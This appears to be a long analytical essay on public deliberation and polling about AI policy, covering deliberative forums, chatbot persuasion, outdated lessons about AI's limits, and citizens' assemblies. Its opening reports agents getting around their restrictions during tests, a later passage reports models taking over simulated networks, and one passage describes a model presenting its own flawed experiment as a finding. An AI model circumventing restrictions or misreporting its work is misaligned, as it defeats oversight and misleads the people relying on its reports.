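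The approval rule shows how a discussion of products can leave out frontier risk. The rule protects users from an agent that makes mistakes but waits for permission, and much less from one that finds a way around its restrictions, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did during tests the following summer. Participants in November 2025 could not have known about those break-ins, but they could have been briefed on loss of control and asked what they would want if an agent did not wait. They might then have talked about testing and release instead of approval buttons.

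The forum also included few frontier companies. Of the six whose leaders signed the accord with President Trump in September 2026, only Meta took part. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, announced that another forum later in 2026 would include more companies and continue the discussion of agents, but no results seem to be available yet.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot instead of a weekend

A weekend with experts and paid participants is expensive, and few people will attend one. The DeliberationBench experiment by Hewitt and colleagues offers evidence on whether something much cheaper could have similar effects. About half of its 65 policy proposals came from the 2023 Meta forum, so it allows a fairly direct comparison between discussing chatbots with other citizens and discussing them with a chatbot.

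The conversations with the AI models lasted 10 minutes on average, and participants typically sent six or seven messages. Of those who discussed the Meta forum's proposals, 44% said afterwards that the chatbot had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 1.3 points on the ten-point scale, counting moves in either direction. Average opinion on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as it had among the forum's American participants.

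One possible explanation is that a chatbot gives people the same information and arguments as a briefing. Another is that some proposals have an obvious objection. Almost anyone who thinks for ten minutes about a company using private conversations without telling people will see the problem, whether a neighbour, an expert or a chatbot prompts them. Hewitt and colleagues did not test factual knowledge, so their results can't show whether people learned anything about how chatbots work or fail.

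The control group's opinions did not clearly follow the same pattern, but that group was only a third the size of the one that discussed policy, so a similar pattern would have been harder to detect.

The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the original deliberative polls but was practically unchanged (+0.03) after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than people with opposing views do. If they are right, a chatbot could teach people about AI without exposing them to the disagreement they would have to settle before a legislature could act.

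Treating the forum as a standard for good influence also requires some trust in it. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* asks readers to assume that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of good influences such as new information and reflection. The 2023 data give that assumption limited support. American participants learned some facts, but only four of their 36 opinion shifts differed clearly from the control group's. Random noise in the forum's results would tend to hide a match with the chatbots, so the similarity Hewitt and colleagues found is probably real. It is less clear that the forum's opinion shifts were improvements.

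Hewitt and colleagues say they would be especially concerned if a model moved opinion away from the deliberative result in a direction that benefited its developer. The six models had very similar effects, which is some evidence that no model favoured its own developer in particular. But all the developers share an interest in light regulation, and comparing their models would not reveal a shared bias. Comparing the models with public deliberation could reveal it if the deliberation were independent of the industry. For the proposals about AI, however, the deliberative result came from a forum that Meta sponsored, and one of the six models was Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

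## What happens when the limits people were taught no longer hold

Participants in the 2023 Meta forum learned that chatbots make things up and can repeat biases in their training data. Researchers in this period also made more specific statements about what AI could not do, which teachers could reasonably have passed on. Some of these statements went out of date in little more than a year. Anyone who learned one of them in 2025 and has not followed the news since would now underrate AI, even though the lesson was accurate at the time.

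| What a teacher could fairly have said | When | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The best AI solves about 5% of a set of research-level maths problems | July 2025 | Overtaken |
| AI may not solve some of those problems for decades | July 2025 | Overtaken |
| No AI has taken over even a small simulated company network in British government tests | Until April 2026 | Overtaken |
| AI cannot do a researcher's work to an employer's standard | 2023–2025 | Still holds |
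| Chatbots invent facts and sources | 2023 | Still holds, but errors are often subtler |
| A fluent, confident answer can be wrong | 2023 | Lasting |
| Developers train a model on data and do not write its rules | 2023 | Lasting |

Lessons about how well AI does a task are temporary, but lessons about how AI systems are made or how they work remain true of better models that developers build in the same way.

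### Limits that disappeared

The maths problems come from FrontierMath, a fixed set of problems that the research group Epoch AI created for comparing models. Professors and postdocs wrote most of its hardest part, Tier 4, each spending weeks on a small piece of research and turning the result into a problem. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports that the best score rose from about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved before.

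Epoch had written beside its sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The mathematician Terence Tao, who saw some of the easier Tier 3 problems in 2024, thought AI might not solve the hardest of those for several years.

The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed another 7 after finding errors. If those errors had made all 19 impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old version, and a score of 5% would equal about 8% on the sound problems. The corrections therefore explain little of the overall rise.

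OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use. But according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, an earlier OpenAI model solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20, whose solutions the company had not seen. The gap could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that the model had simply memorised answers.

Hacking ability is more closely related to frontier risk. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can take over simulated company networks without human help. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to take over the smaller network from start to finish in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network. In December, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber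 test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the new network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer, so even the specialists who commissioned it misjudged how long it would last. The setup contained an error, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

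Games provide a less worrying example. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

### Limits that remain

Epoch also gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In November 2026 it tested six models, including the two that lead its index of general ability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

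*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models in an earlier round met 65% of the criteria for human work, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

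This limit is also shrinking. Epoch dropped one task, basic chart-making, because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

AI systems still scored low on one mathematics test in the late summer of 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four systems solved none. A teacher could use that result today to show what AI can't do, but a score of 5% looked just as reassuring in July 2025.

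### Lessons that last

The lesson that developers train models on data is still true, but it was harder to teach. American participants in the 2023 Meta forum improved only half as much on the question about how chatbots work as on the one about hallucination.

Some lessons combine a lasting fact with a temporary one. In 2023, teachers could say that a chatbot had no information about recent events. A model's training data still ends at some date, but many chatbots can now search the web, so users run into that limit less often.

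AI models still make confident errors, but the usual kind has changed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain where the best models fall short. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and asked it to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major factual errors. But when he asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, the model gave confident interpretations that took no account of what Auden had said about the poem, and it did not catch the omission.

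AI systems' citations have improved but are still unreliable. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, found in October that the best system solved nine of ten problems. The project's reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

A student who learned in 2023 to look out for invented court cases would miss most errors of this kind, but one who learned that good writing is no evidence of a correct answer would still know to check.

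### Judging a warning about the end of 2026

Suppose a woman attends a briefing in July 2025 and learns that the best AI solves 5% of Tier 4. In March 2026, a campaigner warns that AI will solve at least 90% by the end of the year and urges governments to prepare. If she remembers only the 5%, she will probably dismiss the warning, perhaps giving it a 1% chance of being right.

Nobody could have shown her a trend at the briefing, because Tier 4 was new. By March she could look one up. GPT-5 Pro had scored 13% in the autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro had just scored 38%. The best score had risen by 33 points in eight months, and nine months remained until December. A straight line gives:

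38 + 9 × 33/8 = 75%

A straight line is a poor model here, since it would eventually pass 100%. A common alternative is to assume that the odds, meaning the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, grow at a constant rate. They rose from 5/95 = 0.053 to 38/62 = 0.61, or 11.6-fold, in eight months. Nine more months at that rate give:

0.61 × 11.6^(9/8) ≈ 9.7, so the score is 9.7 / 10.7 ≈ 91%

One method puts the December score well below the campaigner's figure and the other puts it just above. She raises her estimate to 50%.

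Then she considers that the trend rests on three scores from models that may have used very different amounts of computing power, and that progress could slow down. Other forecasters were also cautious. In about May 2026, users of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction market where people bet on future events, gave a score of 90% or more only a 4% chance and thought 60–70% was the most likely range. She lowers her estimate to 25%.

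By September the campaigner was right. The woman's three hypothetical estimates have these squared-distance scores (lower is better):

| What she knew | Her estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The score in July 2025 | 1% | 0.98 |
| The score and its trend | 50% | 0.25 |
| The score, its trend and the uncertainty | 25% | 0.56 |

Learning about the uncertainty made her less accurate about this event, though it would have made her more accurate if progress had stalled. It would not necessarily have changed what she wanted the government to do. If preparing costs 1 unit and being unprepared for the event costs 10, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of the event is above 10%. Both of her later estimates are above that threshold, but her first is not.

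Her mistake was to hear "uncertain" as "probably slower". AISI's estimates for hacking show that a trend can also turn out to be faster than it looked. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how the institute measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then did better than earlier projections. Over a year, the two estimates imply very different growth:

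2^(12/8) = 2.8 times

2^(12/4.7) = 5.9 times

There are also arguments for a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, and found that the period of fastest growth had already passed. The early part of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth, so the same data can support very different forecasts. They aimed to show that the exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

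She would learn little about frontier risk even from a perfect forecast of a maths score, because that risk depends on more dangerous abilities and on how well developers control them.

### Why people may underestimate fast growth

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings about AI fail partly because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. If AI's hacking ability doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in two years. Someone who expected it to rise by the same amount every 4.7 months, instead of doubling, would predict only a sixfold rise.

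The general bias is well supported. The experiments that Trippenbach and colleagues cite found it in highly educated people, and even in people who knew about the bias. But none of those experiments tested forecasts about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts that fit the theory. In its spring 2026 survey, the public and the experts gave similar answers about how long a task AI would complete by the end of the year, but they disagreed much more about when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037.

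In the short term, the public expected a doubling from 1.5 to 3 hours in about seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in late 2027, about ten years earlier than the public predicted. Growth bias could produce this gap. But the experts' forecasts also imply a slowdown, and people may have reasons to expect one. The median answers to the two questions may also have come from different people.

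Past forecasts are mixed evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests in which forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and AI experts underestimated it even more. It also reports that models took four years, from 2020 to 2024, to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, so many people expected real progress to take years. OpenAI's o3 model then scored about 76% at the end of 2024. Growth bias does not explain that surprise well, because nothing in the earlier scores pointed to such a jump.

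Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue growth. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the same survey. People who volunteer for such a survey probably follow AI closely and may have seen the past trend, which many other people have not.

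Much public underestimation of AI may simply come from outdated information. Someone who last heard about AI's maths ability in July 2025 will underestimate it even if her arithmetic is right. She needs newer figures, whereas someone with growth bias may need to see the calculation worked out. A survey that only asks people when AI will reach some level doesn't show which of these problems they have.

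### What present failures imply about future danger

An AI's failure at one task is weak evidence about its ability at a very different one. GPT-6 Astra missed an obvious flaw in its own experiment in Epoch's test, but it broke into AISI's hardest network in every run that finished. People who conclude from AI's mistakes that danger is far away often assume that AI acquires abilities in the same order as humans, and a person who can't spot such a flaw seems unlikely to break into a well-defended network.

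Low reliability also matters less for some harms than for ordinary work. No employer would hand a job to a model that succeeds three times in ten, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's smaller network. But if an attacker could make ten attempts, each with an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Real defenders would probably notice some failed attempts and respond, so the true figure would be lower. Still, teaching people about average reliability can lead them to underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

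The reassuring argument is stronger when AI fails at something that a particular harm requires, and keeps failing as models improve. An AI that evaded human control for months would probably have to notice its own mistakes and change its plans. Epoch's results suggest that models still do this poorly, which is some reason to doubt that such a scenario is imminent. The results are much less reassuring about a criminal who uses AI, because the criminal can supply the missing judgement.

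The same failures may also be worrying signs that developers cannot control what they sell, depending on why they happened. A chatbot may invent a case because it lacks the right information, and that problem should shrink as models improve. It may also invent one because its training rewarded a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance. If so, the developer has trained in behaviour it did not want, and a more capable model could have the same fault. First Proof tried to counter this incentive in its October test by deducting points for wrong answers, so that leaving a problem blank was better than guessing.

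Selling an imperfect product is weak evidence of how a company would handle a more dangerous one. A developer may accept mistakes in a tool for writing letters because users can correct them, but be much stricter with a model that can break into networks. People would need evidence about how the developer tests and releases that model to know whether it is stricter.

If AI systems come to invent court cases only rarely, those errors will be a weaker reason to dismiss frontier risk and weaker evidence that companies cannot control AI. People who relied on them for either argument would need to reconsider, but it is unclear how many people do so when a limit they learned about no longer holds.

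None of the public opinion experiments (the Meta forums, the Harvard event and the headline experiments) taught people AI's current limitations and then measured how well they judged frontier risk, so the results don't answer this question.

Researchers could randomly give some people only AI models' current test scores, others the scores and their trends, and others the scores, trends and uncertainty. Each group would then forecast the next year's results and judge several warnings about frontier AI, some sound and some plainly flawed. Soon after a model overcame one of the limits these people had learned, researchers would question them again to see whether they had noticed and whether they had changed their minds about anything else.

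## Briefed citizens judging specific rules

Voters usually have to judge specific proposals about AI, such as whether a government may use it to help decide who gets parole, or whether a company must test a program before selling it. They rarely have to forecast what AI will be able to do. In three studies, researchers briefed people on AI and then asked about proposals like these. The proposals came from public services and legislation, whereas those in the Meta forums came from a company's products.

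### Refugees, sick leave and parole in Norway

Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, report a deliberative poll that they held in Norway in June and September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. It covered three decisions in which AI could help. Arnesen, in *Enhancing public sector AI*, explains how Norwegian officials made each of them at the time:

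- Caseworkers chose a municipality for each refugee by hand, using data about the refugee.
- The welfare agency, NAV, picked which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. AI could predict how long each person's leave would last.
- Caseworkers assessed prisoners for parole. Some other countries use software that predicts reoffending, which is controversial, but Norway did not.

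The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the national population registry, and 207 of them, less than 1%, took part. Participants resembled non-participants in gender, income and place of birth, but 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of non-participants.

Of the 207 participants, 118 discussed AI and the other 89, the control group, discussed carbon capture and storage. Both groups read a briefing, then attended a five-hour online event where they talked in small groups with an automated moderator and put questions to experts. This is a better comparison than the one in the 2023 Meta forum, where the control group only filled in questionnaires. If friendly discussion made people more positive about technology in general, the carbon group's support for AI should have risen too.

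It barely changed. The article's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support before and after on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly):

| Use of AI | AI group | Carbon group | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Choosing whom to invite to sick-leave meetings | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | +0.80 |
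| Deciding on parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | +0.97 |

On parole, the AI group went from slightly against to slightly in favour. The supplement's own regression gives effects between 0.85 and 1.00, although it seems to swap the labels for refugees and parole. With so few people, the size of the effects is uncertain. For sick leave, the regression's 95% confidence interval is:

0.854 ± 1.96 × 0.278 = 0.31 to 1.40

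Taking part therefore raised support for all three uses, but by how much is unclear.

### Whether knowledge raised the support

Arnesen and colleagues conclude that participants supported AI more after learning about the concrete uses, and present this as experimental evidence for a link found in earlier surveys. But like other deliberative polls, the experiment tested the effect of the whole event and did not vary knowledge separately.

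The measure of knowledge was also weak. Participants rated their own knowledge of each subject on a five-point scale and took no factual test, and people can feel better informed without having learned much. Compared with the carbon group, the AI group's ratings rose by 0.38 points for AI and machine learning, 0.52 for how the authorities currently settle refugees and 0.48 for how NAV currently chooses people for meetings. Norwegians in general also rated their knowledge of AI higher in 2023 than in 2021, which the supplement attributes to the attention ChatGPT received.

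Suppose that knowledge alone explained the increase in support for using AI to settle refugees. Each step of knowledge would then have to add:

0.88 / 0.52 = 1.7 steps of support

Going from no knowledge to very good knowledge is a rise of four steps. At 1.7 steps of support per step of knowledge, that would add 6.8 steps of support, but the support scale spans only six. Either something besides knowledge also raised support, or people's ratings of their own knowledge understate how much they learned. The ratings could understate it because people who spend an afternoon on machine learning may discover how little they knew and then rate themselves more strictly.

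Parole is no help in settling this. Support rose most there, but the questionnaire did not ask how well people knew the parole system.

Arguments in the discussions may have persuaded people, but deliberation doesn't always make people like the technology they discuss. In *Deliberative polling increases non-expert confidence in assessments about carbon dioxide removal technologies*, Tvinnereim, Andersen and colleagues (2026) also used online groups drawn at random from the Norwegian population. Deliberation improved participants' opinion of one method of removing carbon dioxide and did not significantly change their opinion of four others.

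Some of what the AI group learned was about how officials make decisions now, which was the subject of two of the three knowledge questions. A person who learns that a caseworker matches refugees to towns by hand may conclude that software could hardly do worse. That is a sensible reason to support AI, but it would not apply to jobs that no human already does.

The poll's three examples could also matter, because in each one AI would help a public agency with a task it already had. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025), a page about the research project behind the poll, summarises an experiment in which 4,569 Norwegians read about a teacher using AI to help assess students, or an official using it to divide money among schools. Using AI made both seem less warm and less competent, which made their decisions less acceptable. The effect was stronger for public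 servants who deal with citizens directly. These participants had no briefing, so either that or the different examples could explain why the result differs from the poll's. Within the poll, support rose by similar amounts for a routine invitation to a meeting and for a prisoner's release, so the choice among the three uses probably mattered little.

The same project surveyed 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators. The administrators reported knowing the most about AI and were the most supportive of using it for refugees, while citizens reported knowing the least and were the most sceptical. This fits the idea that knowledge raises support, but administrators also stand to save time if AI takes over some of their work.

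Learning about the uses probably contributed to the higher support in the poll. The experiment can't show how much of the rise it caused.

### A deliberation on a law that Colorado replaced

In October 2025, participants in a US national deliberative poll discussed rules for AI rather than uses of it. They considered the proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI law, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. That law applied to software that helps make decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or medical coverage, but not to chatbots or other generative AI.

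The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use AI. The lab's summary leaves the results for individual proposals to a final report.

The sample sizes limit what any of those results could show. If about half of each group supported a proposal after the event, the margins of error for the difference between participants and controls would be:

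National: 1.96 × √(0.25/202 + 0.25/273) = 9 points

Colorado: 1.96 × √(0.25/52 + 0.25/67) = 18 points

Asking the same people beforehand narrows these margins. The members of the Colorado group would live under the law themselves, but their answers could still reveal only large effects.

In the same month, a different group began to settle the law's future. Technology companies had objected to the law from the start. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that they warned its detailed disclosures would force developers out of the state. Several attempts to amend the law failed, and legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Governor Jared Polis then assembled a working group that included industry representatives and experts on civil rights and privacy. According to the law firm Clark Hill (2026), the group worked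 in private until March 2026, when Polis announced that it had unanimously agreed on a new plan.

Meanwhile, xAI challenged the law in court, and the Justice Department joined the case. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it would take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delayed it.

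Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the replacement law drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing discrimination law. Companies no longer have to write a risk management policy or assess the software's impact before using it. They must still tell people before using it to help make an important decision about them. Anyone who is turned down can correct their data and ask for a human review. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law might override even this version.

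Arnold & Porter traces the rewrite to criticism from industry, pressure from Washington and the working group's negotiations, and does not mention the Stanford poll. Seven months after the participants judged the rules, some of those rules no longer existed. Their opinions could still inform a future law, but there is no sign that they affected this one.

### Registered voters who heard both sides

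Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a cheaper way to brief people. In February 2024, their programme at the University of Maryland ran what it calls a policymaking simulation with 3,610 registered American voters. Each person read a briefing online and rated strong arguments for and against each proposal before making a recommendation. Experts on both sides of the debate had reviewed the text. Participants did not talk to one another.

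Majorities of both parties supported every proposal, including these:

| Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before companies deploy AI that makes important decisions | 81% | 76% | 88% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 77% | 74% | 82% |
| Companies must tell the government how they trained an AI | 72% | 67% | 81% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 83% | 85% |
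| A federal agency for AI | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| A treaty banning weapons that choose to fire on their own | 81% | 77% | 85% |
| An international agency to regulate large-scale AI | 77% | 71% | 84% |

The parties nearly agreed on deepfakes and disagreed most about disclosure of training information and the two new agencies. This suggests that they disagree more about government power than about AI.

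The 81% in the first row is support for testing programs that decide, for instance, who gets a loan, a job or food stamps. It doesn't show support for testing frontier models before release. The tests would check for violations of regulations, poor professional practice, weak security and bias, and a model that could help an attacker break into networks might pass all of them.

The last row comes much closer to frontier risk. Before judging the proposed agency, voters read that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could escape human control and cause massive harm, and that other experts consider this fear unrealistic and without evidence. The treaty would require countries to ensure that people could always shut down large-scale AI, and inspectors would check. More than three quarters of these voters, including 71% of Republicans, wanted the United States to work for such a treaty.

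However, Kull and colleagues asked for opinions only after the briefing and had no control group, so we can't tell from the figures whether the briefing changed anyone's mind. The wording may also have increased support for the proposals by comparing AI testing to drug testing, and the treaty to existing ones on nuclear and biochemical weapons. These comparisons are fair, but they are also arguments for the proposals.

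Majorities found four of the five arguments against pre-testing convincing, but 81% still supported it. Some people may have weighed the drawbacks and accepted them. Others may call any reasonable-sounding statement convincing, and a questionnaire with only strong arguments can't distinguish the two groups.

Later surveys have covered some of the same topics. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) also presented arguments for and against 79 policies, but these were economic policies, such as wage insurance, not safety rules. NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) reported a June poll in which 68% of Americans supported a formal review process for advanced AI models.

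That 68% is 13 points below the Maryland figure for pre-testing, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of a briefing, because the two questions concerned different kinds of AI and were asked two years apart. Wording can also easily produce a gap this large. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026. The share who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%.

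### People who had to choose between rules

An international survey gives a better idea of what people want without a long briefing. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents read only a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare before judging proposals on that subject.

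Americans gave an average answer of 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether AI requires regulation, and the average was above the midpoint in each of the seven countries. People evidently do not need a briefing like Maryland's to strongly support regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg then used a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals and chose between the two in each pair. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The survey combined these features at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

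Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

The 12 points understate the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim and respondents could not choose between aims. In the remaining 57%, the gap must have been about:

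12 / 0.57 = 21 points, or roughly 60% to 40%

This preference is clear but much narrower than the Maryland percentages suggest. A likely reason is that the Maryland voters had read arguments about each rule's drawbacks but could approve it without giving up anything specific. When people have to choose between safety and innovation, many choose innovation at least some of the time.

The results on international rules differ even more. Americans in the conjoint experiment had no clear preference between national and international regulation, whereas 77% of the Maryland voters wanted an international agency. The briefing could explain the difference, but Maryland's question did not offer national rules as an alternative, and someone who supports international regulation might be just as happy with a good federal law. The studies also asked about different kinds of AI, and police software raises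 fewer problems across borders than AI that might escape human control.

Lundgren and Tallberg also tested people's knowledge with three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. People who got all three right supported regulation more than the rest did, after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, ideology and other differences. In the German survey by Cremaschi and colleagues, by contrast, feeling informed was almost unrelated to support for legal requirements. Lundgren and Tallberg's result is somewhat better evidence about actual knowledge, but it is still a correlation. Knowing the name of an AI company may mainly be a sign that someone follows the news.

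### Approving a use and wanting rules for it

The Norwegians became more favourable to AI after a briefing, while the Maryland voters strongly favoured restricting it after theirs. These results are compatible because the Norwegians were asked whether public agencies should be open to using AI for a particular task, and the Maryland voters were asked whether programs should have to pass a test first. A person can want both, and may accept AI in parole decisions only because someone has tested it for bias.

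Greater enthusiasm for AI after a class is therefore not evidence that people want less oversight, as results from the 2023 Meta forum also suggested. No participant in the Norwegian or Maryland study was asked both kinds of question.

The Norwegian result probably carries over least to frontier models. A settlement office could compare the AI's suggestions with caseworkers' choices for a year, see which refugees found work, and drop the software if it did worse. Learning how such a system works gives people good grounds for trusting or rejecting it. There may be no comparable trial for loss of control, since the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again. Frontier models also have no single task they can be judged on. People who come to trust AI with refugee placement have learned little about whether a company can contain a model that writes its own software.

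The Maryland study offers more evidence, because one of its proposals dealt directly with AI that people can't control. The 77% support is evidence that Americans who have read both sides will back strong rules against that danger. But nobody asked them how likely they thought the danger was or whether the briefing had changed their estimate, so the result doesn't show that they judged it well. Participants in the Engagious focus groups supported testing and a kill switch whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and the same may be true of some voters in the Maryland study. Support could also shrink if a treaty had drawbacks, such as slower medical research or an advantage for China.

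Rules on present harms can still help with frontier risk if legislators combine them with frontier rules in one law. Arnold & Porter notes that a Connecticut act of 2026 regulates AI in employment decisions and protects whistleblowers who work for frontier developers. Someone who supported the act because of unfair hiring software would also have helped make frontier companies less secretive. But participants in these studies could only respond to proposals that others had written. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they could not ask for a rule on frontier models that was not on the list.

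## Citizens' assemblies on AI and what they recommended

In November 2025, a citizens' assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days writing its own proposals on AI. The members came from 734 people who had answered a survey, and 63% of those respondents were worried about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. None of the assembly's proposals dealt directly with that danger.

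### From 7,000 letters to 40 citizens

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva organised a citizens' assembly on artificial intelligence. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in deliberation, designed and led the sessions (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random. About a tenth of the recipients filled in the online survey, and 177 of them offered to attend all four days. The organisers then drew 40 people in a lottery weighted so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and political position.

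| | Answered the survey | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| From the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The weighting overcorrected the surplus of graduates among the volunteers and partly corrected the shortage of people on the political right. It did not account for people's interest in AI or their opinion of it. EPFL thinks the technical subject may have put off some people who felt unfamiliar with AI, and they are the people a public class would most want to reach. Still, 53% of those who answered described themselves as not very or not at all familiar with AI.

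On the first day, Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, explained the history of AI, how it works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. He also covered open models and Swiss AI projects. Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, both members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, then discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. On the second day, Salathé and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ spoke about the changes AI is bringing.

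Participants spent the rest of the first weekend listing problems in small groups and voting on them, which left eight clusters. On the third day they reduced these to five issues by merging some and no longer treating one as a separate theme. Five groups then each wrote objectives for one issue. On the last day, the assembly discussed draft proposals, voted where people disagreed, and edited the final text together on a large screen.

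The 20 proposals included a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. The assembly also wanted an independent body to audit good practice and a task force against cybercrime that AI makes worse. It proposed spending more on sports clubs, scouts and theatre so that people would keep meeting in person.

### The worry that dropped out

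The survey had asked people to choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* gives the share of respondents who chose each of the top three. For the others, the assembly's report gives only shares of all answers. Data protection received 36.4% of the answers and 68% of respondents chose it, so each person gave about 68 / 36.4 = 1.87 answers. Multiplying by 1.87 gives the last three percentages in this table:

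| Priority | Chosen by | What the assembly did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 68% | Part of the issue on responsible practices |
| Ethical guidelines and transparency | 41% | An audit body and labels |
| Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 40% | No issue of its own |
| Preventing unemployment and supporting workers | 17% | A whole issue |
| The economy | 12% | Lasting funds for AI research |
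| Equal access to AI | 10% | A whole issue, together with education |

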